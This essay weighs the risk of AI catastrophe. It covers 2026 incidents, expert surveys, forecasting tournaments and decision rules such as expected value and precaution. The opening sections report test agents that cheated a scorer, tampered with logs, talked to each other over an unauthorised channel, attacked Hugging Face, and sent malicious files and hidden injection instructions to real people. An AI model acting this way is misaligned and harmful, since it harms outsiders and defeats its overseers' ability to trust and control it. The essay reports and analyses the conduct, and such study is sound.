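While OpenAI was running agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 helped attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating why. The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary under the same title that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring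 program accept their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to understand how the scorer worked.

Six days is a short time to establish the motives of 1,200 agents, and 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI also controlled access, on terms that a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online discussion of the findings, called extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. However, METR said that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI made none that were important to its conclusions. METR's account of what the agents did is therefore fairly secure, more so than its account of why they did it.

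The second incident happened at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose job includes testing models for this sort of danger. AISI ran a hacking evaluation 122 times and counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, spread across 10 of the runs. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. According to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm.

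Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that average covers seven models. Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, so its own rate was probably well above 8%.

### Misaligned agents or poor security?

In October 2026 Bloomberg's editors argued that incidents like these were grounds for prudence more than panic. Their editorial, which The Korea Times also ran as *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, attributes the incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering. The editors think developers can mitigate these flaws with known practices, such as isolating the systems under test and continuously monitoring their behaviour. They also point out that newer models often do better than older ones on safety benchmarks, and that hackers have mostly used AI to apply traditional methods faster or more skilfully.

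The editors are right about the security. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the agents did not break out of anything. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity ran from 25 to 28 July, so closer monitoring could have stopped it much sooner. OpenAI's 1,200 isolated agents should never have been able to communicate with one another.

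Poor security does not explain why the agents attacked anyone. Seven models took part in the same AISI evaluation, and one of them, Mythos 5, produced 17 of the 19 actions. If the arrangements alone had caused the behaviour, we would expect it to be spread more evenly across the models. Some of the others may simply have lacked the skill to think of these attacks, which would not be reassuring about their safety. Either way, both the open connection and something about Mythos 5 mattered.

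The Hugging Face agents also count as misaligned, because OpenAI wanted them to solve the exercises and they instead tried to get the scorer to accept false solutions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit who grants wishes in ways the wisher did not want. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay in Breakthrough Journal, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. Misalignment does not require volition, though, and the essay agrees that there is still reason for concern.

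Carlsmith's argument requires misaligned systems to seek power over people. Getting a better test score doesn't obviously require such power, but the Hugging Face agents broke into another company's systems because doing so helped them pursue one. Carlsmith worries that capable systems will seek power for the same kind of reason, as a means to whatever else they are pursuing. The attack is therefore some evidence for his premise that alignment is difficult. It provides little evidence about whether humanity would lose control altogether, because people discovered the attack and stopped it.

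The AISI case is harder to interpret because nobody knows how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it mistook them for part of the exercise, better information might have prevented the attempt. If it knew they were real and carried on, that is much more worrying, although the harm to the victims would be the same in both cases.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, and one declined to take part after describing the plan as malicious.

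Choosing between the two explanations would require knowing whether OpenAI's training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. METR has called for independent investigators to examine that question and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months. If training did reward the behaviour, isolating the agents better would protect outsiders but wouldn't remove the tendency.

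Both explanations are probably partly true. But the security explanation is less comforting than Bloomberg's editors suggest. A leading AI company and a government safety institute both failed to contain their agents in the same month, even though the practices that would have helped were well known. Carlsmith's premises about damage and loss of control depend on whether people take such precautions in time. The editors themselves mention that OpenAI had recently withheld its latest model over safety concerns, which suggests that the known practices at least take time to apply.

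### Does being right about capabilities make someone right about danger?

In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman (2026) suggests judging the danger by experts' track records instead of going through the premises. He asks readers to imagine two groups of experts, one that says reasonable things but has been wrong about AI for a decade, and another that sounds insane but has been right. His main example of a failed sceptic is the critic Ed Zitron. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one wrong. Bregman places Daniel Kokotajlo in the second group. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. He is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, in which AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons in 2030. Bregman thinks Kokotajlo's record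 is a reason to take that prospect seriously too.

AI capabilities have advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little.

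But these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do and how many people would use it. The writer Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve fast, which he accepts, from the prediction that it will transform the world. He asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Their absence does not refute *AI 2027*, because the worst events it predicts are still years away, but nobody can yet count those predictions as successes. In Carlsmith's terms, a perfect record on capabilities would justify complete confidence that APS systems are coming, which would raise his 5% estimate to about 8%, as calculated above.

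Bregman's two groups also leave out the people whose arguments most need an answer. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, has argued that something like human-level AI may already exist. Yet in Mounk's interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he rates extinction by AI about as likely as an alien landing and blames science fiction for the fear. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. Zitron's bad predictions are not evidence against any of them. Kaplan's argument is not strong, since a danger can feature in films and still be real, but it needs an answer on its merits.

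Todd found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic about the pace of progress. If accurate forecasts of capabilities made people authorities on danger, these leaders would also be authorities, but they disagree with one another about the danger.

A good record of forecasting AI progress does justify some trust in a person's forecasts of danger, because people who forecast AI well probably understand the systems better than people who forecast it badly. Carlsmith's expectation of warning shots was a prediction about how AI would behave, and the July incidents fit it reasonably well. A long run of correct predictions like this would be much better evidence about danger than a correct guess about chatbot users. So far there are only a few, and none involves AI systems gaining lasting power over people.

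Bregman also writes that the world is running five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That claim comes from the AI Futures Project's November revision, which relied on METR's partly redacted report, so it is not a separate confirmation.

Bregman's argument works best against people who deny that AI is improving. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that the change will be slower and smaller than the worried expect. He adds that sceptics must allow for being wrong, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Bregman's practical advice does not depend on showing that catastrophe is near. Foster (2026), in *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, reports that in a video version Bregman tells viewers to contact their representatives, protest, donate to safety organisations and talk to people. Foster finds this absurdly tame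 for an approaching apocalypse, but it would be a sensible response to a risk of 5%.

### Why experts disagree

Extinction scenarios are far from an expert consensus, as Bloomberg's editors say, but experts have not agreed that the danger is negligible either. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that roughly 40% of machine learning researchers in an AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes from AI more than a 10% chance.

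Severin Field's survey asked 111 AI experts what they believed about AI risk and how well they knew the arguments. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a person can think a risk is exaggerated and still want somebody to work on it.

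Field found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, and others saw future AI as an agent that might resist. Average answers suggest that safety researchers and academics disagree much more about whether people could stop a dangerous system than about whether one might arise. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.71 on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, and academics averaged 3.35. On whether people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93.

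The least concerned respondents also knew least about safety research. Of all those surveyed, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. The abstract's claim that only 21% had heard of it does not fit this figure. Field suggests that better explanations of such concepts would help. But perhaps the least concerned respondents know little about safety research because they find the danger implausible and don't bother to read about it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

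All this comes from a small sample. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

A newer survey has a similar weakness. In October 2026 Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, as Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Asked for the greatest AI risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose structural harms such as concentrated power, and 20.4% chose misalignment. The ranking does not show how large the researchers think these risks are. Asked more directly, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Even so, nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good. The survey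 also found that 39.2% wanted slower development of frontier systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt.

Surveys like these record opinions more easily than the reasoning behind them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to recover that reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where each pair disagreed.

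Causal claims accounted for 40.1% of the basic disagreements and forecasts for 25.7%, both well above their share of the premises. Present facts accounted for 19%, about half their share of the premises, and values for 11.1%. For instance, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether other AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable.

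Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and some of these pairs set remarks from 2018 against remarks from 2026. Language models also supplied premises that speakers had left unstated and judged where the arguments diverged. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but they checked only the extraction. The main result is still believable, partly because an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months reached the same conclusion. Those experts' views barely converged, so knowing the source of a disagreement may not be enough to end it.

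If the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, new evidence should change some people's views more than others'. Ten of the optimistic arguments relied on the assumption that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and faster progress directly weakens them. Another six relied on the idea that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it, whereas evolution produced ours. The speed of progress doesn't bear on that idea, but the attack on Hugging Face does, because nobody designed the agents to carry it out.

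## Can a catastrophe that has never happened be given a probability?

Insurers can estimate the chance that a house will burn down because many houses have already burned down. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and there could never be one for human extinction, which can happen only once. Any probability must therefore be based on something else, and critics doubt that anything else is good enough.

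The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the whole subject because, as Koçak and colleagues reconstruct his argument, claims that nobody can test are religious speculation, not science. He also sees a contradiction in imagining an AI capable enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

A system can be very good at pursuing a goal nobody intended, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were, so the alleged contradiction is not a serious problem.

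The complaint about testing is stronger, but it applies equally to the opposite view. Only a catastrophe could refute the claim that AI will never cause one, so if every claim that nobody can test safely is mere speculation, this one is too.

### What people can test in advance

Researchers can test several of the earlier steps in Carlsmith's argument, though not the final one. METR's measurements bear on whether very capable planning systems are coming. Laboratory experiments can show whether a training method produces systems with unintended aims. Incidents show how quickly people notice a misbehaving system and whether they manage to stop it. But no present experiment can show whether a system far more capable than its overseers would behave like the weaker ones studied so far.

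Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Suppose that on one view, misaligned superhuman systems will probably destroy humanity soon after someone builds them, and there is a 2% chance that weaker systems will do it first. On a rival view, AI is harmless. The probability of surviving until superhuman systems are built is then 98% on the first view and 100% on the second, so surviving that whole period should barely change anyone's mind about which view is right.

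The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.98 / 1, or 0.98. Multiplying a person's prior odds on the high-risk view by this ratio gives their new odds. Someone who started at even odds moves from 1:1 to 0.98:1, or from 50% to 49.5%. Someone who started at 90% falls to 89.8%. Both sides expected the models so far to leave humanity alive, so a critic who points out that they have done so offers little evidence against the high-risk view.

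To make the high-risk view testable, a believer has to name something observable before the catastrophe that is more probable on this view than on its rivals. Suppose the believer gives a 60% probability to independent testers finding, by a stated date, that a model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, while a rival gives it 15%. If the testers find this, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a person who started at even odds between the two views moves to 80% on the high-risk view. If they don't, the ratio is 0.40 / 0.85, and the same person falls to 32%. Either result would change that person's estimate far more than the fact that no catastrophe has happened yet.

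The believer also has to accept the fall to 32%. Someone who takes disobedient models as proof of danger and obedient ones as proof of hidden intentions has not made a prediction. Making one is harder for people who think a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, because on their view good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. But they can still predict that models will behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, and testers can look for that. Sceptics have to make a prediction too. If nothing short of a catastrophe would raise their estimate, their view is no more testable than that of a believer who counts any behaviour as proof of danger.

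### Three ways to justify a number

Testing parts of an argument does not produce a probability for the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, contend that nobody has a method of producing one that governments should act on. They argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not an explanation. They do not object to forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic activity, and they largely agree that unique events can have probabilities. They consider three ways a forecaster might try to convince a sceptic.

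The first is *inductive*, from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Even for car insurance, no class is uniquely correct, but choosing a different one does not change the estimate very much. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They seem right, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the class chosen: it will be high if based on species that met a more intelligent competitor and low if based on earlier inventions.

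*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already argued that this difficulty is common in managing risk. The engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people have to decide with whatever rough judgements they have. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to avoid estimates altogether, but a weaker defence of any particular estimate, because the *Challenger* engineers could at least examine parts from earlier shuttle flights, and nobody has a superintelligent system to examine.

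*Deductive* estimates come from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid that nobody has ever seen. They use records of thousands of small impacts to work out how often large ones should occur, and they can calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters have assumed that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shakier than any in the asteroid case, and it does not address loss of control. Carlsmith's argument has a deductive form, but the probabilities he multiplies for its six premises are judgements, so the result is also a judgement.

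That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, a generalist with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed among themselves, even after months of trying to persuade one another. A quarter of them gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

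*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that track records can show whom to believe about AI progress, but not about extinction. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Telling which was better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring rule and around a trillion with another, if the two forecast different sets of events with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1.

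Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on events with a true chance below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with the first scoring rule. If all the questions were about such rare events, about a thousand would be enough. So we can find out who exaggerates rare risks in general. But nobody can find a thousand rare events that resemble losing control of AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes is a stronger objection than their statistical one.

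They also thought that if anyone's estimates deserved some weight, the superforecasters' did, but later evidence makes this doubtful. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. This removes much of the reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, though it does not show that the experts' estimate is right.

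A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that probabilities of AI catastrophe are useless. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will kill everyone if nobody tries to stop it, but the reader saw no clear equivalent for AI, because developers make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful. A milder conclusion is that forecasters should state how they assume people will respond to the risk, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown.

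Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a number has no authority of its own. They infer that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is less convincing because, as another reader objected, it is also a confident claim about an unprecedented event. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure that restrictions would increase it.

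### When the argument itself may be wrong

A person can give a careful argument for a precise probability and still have made a mistake somewhere. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The argument supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What the reader wants is P(X), the probability all things considered:

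P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose someone presents an argument that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 90%. A reader thinks the argument has a 0.2 chance of being sound and would put the risk at 2% if it is not. The reader's probability should be

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.016 = 0.196

or 19.6%. The reader has moved a long way down from 90% without finding any particular mistake. But the reader also has to stay a long way above 2%, despite thinking that the argument is probably wrong. To get the total down to 3%, the reader would have to give the argument only about a 1% chance of being sound. It is therefore a mistake to hear an alarming argument, suspect a flaw and go back to believing exactly what one believed before.

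The same formula raises very low estimates. In Ord and colleagues' example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe. The second term comes to one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report's argument was flawed than that it was sound.

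Ord and colleagues were writing about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that one physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same allowance for flaws in the argument, the estimate would again be one in a million, even if the physicist had said 10⁻⁸⁰. The allowance was only an illustration, and the collider may well have been much safer than that. To show that it was, physicists needed better reasons to trust their argument.

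To gauge how often careful arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is a lower limit on the share of flawed papers, since many errors never lead to retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained mistakes, mostly in rounding or copying.

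"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Carlsmith's calculation of AI risk is a single multiplication that anyone can check. The theory is the weak part, because there is no established account of what highly capable systems will pursue. Arguments about AI are therefore much more likely to be unsound than arguments in physics, which is a problem for optimists too. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 5% if it were, the total risk is about 0.5%, or five thousand times the original figure.

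People who use the formula should avoid counting the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's 5% already reflects his doubts about each premise, so a reader should discount it further only for problems he left out, such as a badly chosen set of premises. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, and the formula cannot solve this problem. The 0.2 and the 2% are judgements too, but the formula stops people from ignoring them, as they do whenever they take an argument's conclusion at face value or dismiss it completely.

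### Selection among arguments and arguers

Ord and colleagues note that a hidden flaw in one argument is less dangerous when a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion. If ten people learned the subject from one another, their essays are not independent arguments. The forecaster Nuño Sempere doubts high estimates of AI risk partly because of selection effects among both the arguments and the people who make them.

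If a hundred people spend years looking for reasons to expect a catastrophe, and five spend an occasional evening looking for reasons not to, the hundred will probably produce more arguments, and more polished ones, even if the five are right. A newcomer who reads everything will find the case for danger stronger, partly just because more work went into it.

Self-selection makes this worse. People who find the arguments convincing may take jobs in AI safety and write more of them, while those who find them silly work on something else. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often become AI researchers because they already believe AI can change the world, and that in some circles giving a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They also think forecasting attracts people who worry about extinction.

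These are good reasons to give less weight to how many people believe the risk is high. They are much weaker reasons to reject an argument one has checked for oneself, although anyone who has checked it should wonder whether they have heard the best objections. Selection can also bias opinion toward low estimates, because people who think AI is safe are more likely to build it and then have a financial interest in continuing to think so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set the possibility aside because only high estimates are used to justify restricting people's freedom. That is a view about who should bear the burden of proof, and it does not show that the risk is low.

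One remedy is to pay capable outsiders to study the arguments and see whether they change their minds.

### Two months of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project with 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of them.

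Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the earlier definition of catastrophe, because people could permanently lose control of the future without dying out or becoming poor.

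| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate explained little of even this small movement. Six of the concerned lowered their estimates, and three of those six cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disagreement about capabilities does not explain it either, since both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

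Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates. The best one for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation in the wild. A typical pair of opponents started 22.7 percentage points apart and expected the answer to narrow the gap to about 21.5.

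The narrowing would also come mostly from testers finding no such abilities, in which case Yael's estimate would fall from 22.9% to 19.4%. If they did find them, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% while Blake's barely moved from 0.2%, so the pair would disagree more than before. Other skeptics would react more strongly, and the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. But the median skeptic saw only a 1% chance that testers would find such abilities, so this possibility contributed little to the expected narrowing.

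Several much-discussed questions, such as whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year, made no difference to the median person in either group. The most informative question for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Each side was therefore partly waiting for its own members to do so first, which may be sensible, since respected colleagues would presumably have a reason.

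The study is an imperfect test of selection because the researchers chose participants who disagreed, and people who have already studied a question and rejected the worry differ from ordinary newcomers. With only 22 participants, the exact percentages are also not very informative. Nor is the small movement in beliefs unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars about joint projects with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

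*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* argues that exercises like this give readers numbers from excellent forecasters but no usable model of the world behind them, though it rates this study the best of those it discusses. The study does show where the models differ. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while the concerned started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Evidence from the next few years can do little to settle which starting point is better.

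The two groups were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including large falls in population or well-being. The skeptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing, with the median skeptic expecting AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450 and the median concerned participant expecting this in 2045.

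Many of the skeptics also thought their own low estimates were worryingly high. One said governments should respond to a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. That may be right for measures with few drawbacks, but a halt to development with serious drawbacks could be worthwhile at 25% and not at 1%.

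## How should one decide when the probabilities are unreliable?

A government has to decide whether to restrict AI while careful people put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Some decision rules use a rough probability anyway, and others use none. The rules also differ on whether critics must show that AI is dangerous or developers must show that it is safe.

### Expected value and the mugger

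The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest *expected value*, which is the sum of the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of human extinction from 5% to 4%. With about 8 billion people alive, it would save 80 million lives in expectation. If the true risk were ten times lower, and the measure cut it by the same proportion, it would still save 8 million. Because the loss is so large, the rule can clearly favour one option even when the probability is very unreliable.

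The same feature can lead to absurd results. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He offers to repay the money many times over, but Pascal thinks larger repayments less likely and refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal gives a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has them and will keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Since the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain, in happy days, is

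10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99

and he hands over the wallet. Once he has settled on one probability for promises of any size, the mugger only has to promise enough.

Some people dismiss concern about AI as a similar trick, in which a huge imagined loss makes up for a negligible probability. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chairs the international report on AI safety, replies in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the probability is not negligible. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. Even if 5% is much too high, the true figure could be vastly greater than the probability Pascal gave the mugger.

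However, no single person controls the whole 5%. Suppose someone's career in AI safety would reduce the risk by a millionth of its size. The chance that this career prevents a catastrophe is then 0.05 × 0.000001, or 5 in 100 million. A critic might call it Pascalian to devote a career to such a small chance.

But it is one share of a substantial chance. If a million people could each do the same and their effects added up, they would remove the whole 5%. If a million people each paid a different mugger at Pascal's odds, the chance that any of them got anything would be only about one in 10 billion. Voters reason similarly when they turn out for a large election that one vote will almost certainly not decide. The millionth is the more doubtful number, because nobody can measure it. The same career might instead increase the risk by a millionth, for instance by helping a company build more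 capable models.

One way to avoid Pascal's mugging is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* seeks a principled basis for this, while acknowledging that some arbitrariness remains. It also criticises the current use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. With a cut-off of one in a trillion, we would ignore the mugger's offer but still consider both the 5% and the 5 in 100 million probabilities.

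Cut-offs have a drawback, however. Suppose someone starts with a guaranteed prize and can repeatedly multiply the chance of winning by 0.99 in exchange for a vastly better prize. Each trade looks good, but after 1,000 of them the chance of winning anything is about 4 in 100,000. Someone who always trades ends up like Pascal, giving up a guaranteed prize for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Someone who stops must turn down a vastly better prize because the chance of winning it is slightly lower. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the first attitude recklessness and the second timidity. They argue that recklessness causes problems like Pascal's even for people who reject expected utility theory.

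A government facing a 5% risk doesn't have to solve this puzzle, but it faces a related one. If the loss includes all future generations, even a moderate probability makes the expected loss so large that nothing else seems to count. Munthe (2019) worries in *The Black Hole Challenge* that existential risks seem to give people reason to abandon all other projects and commit every resource to them. A measure against one existential risk can also worsen another. Halting AI might leave humanity exposed to engineered diseases for longer, as Stephen McAleese argued about slowing it down. When both options risk vast losses, small differences between two poorly known probabilities can determine which one looks better.

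### The precautionary principle

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for acting against serious possible harm before anyone has proven it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. At the 1998 Wingspread conference, a group of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further, agreeing that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment and that those who propose a risky activity should bear the burden of proof.

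Some philosophers turn the principle into a precise rule called *maximin*, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can be far too cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. If each option has a 99% chance of its better outcome, their expected values are 6.99 and 14.9, so following maximin would be silly.

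Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, proposed in 2006 that people should use maximin only under certain conditions, adapted from John Rawls. Probabilities must be unavailable or extremely insecure. The decision-makers must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that caution guarantees. The options they reject must have possible outcomes that are both realistic and unacceptable. He gives buying insurance as an everyday example.

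AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly well, since estimates of the risk are so far apart. But people are not completely ignorant. Someone confident that the risk lies between 0.1% and 25% knows something useful, which maximin ignores.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but whether it is a realistic possibility is more controversial. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher writing about climate uncertainty, observes that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree that precaution is warranted only against realistic possibilities, not far-fetched fantasies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, based for example on precedent, analogy or explanatory power. The mugger's threat fails this condition because nobody has such an argument for magic from the Seventh Dimension. AI agents have already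 attacked outside computers in pursuit of unintended goals, which provides some precedent for losing control of a system, though not for losing control of the future. That seems enough to call the threat from AI realistic, though not to show that it is likely.

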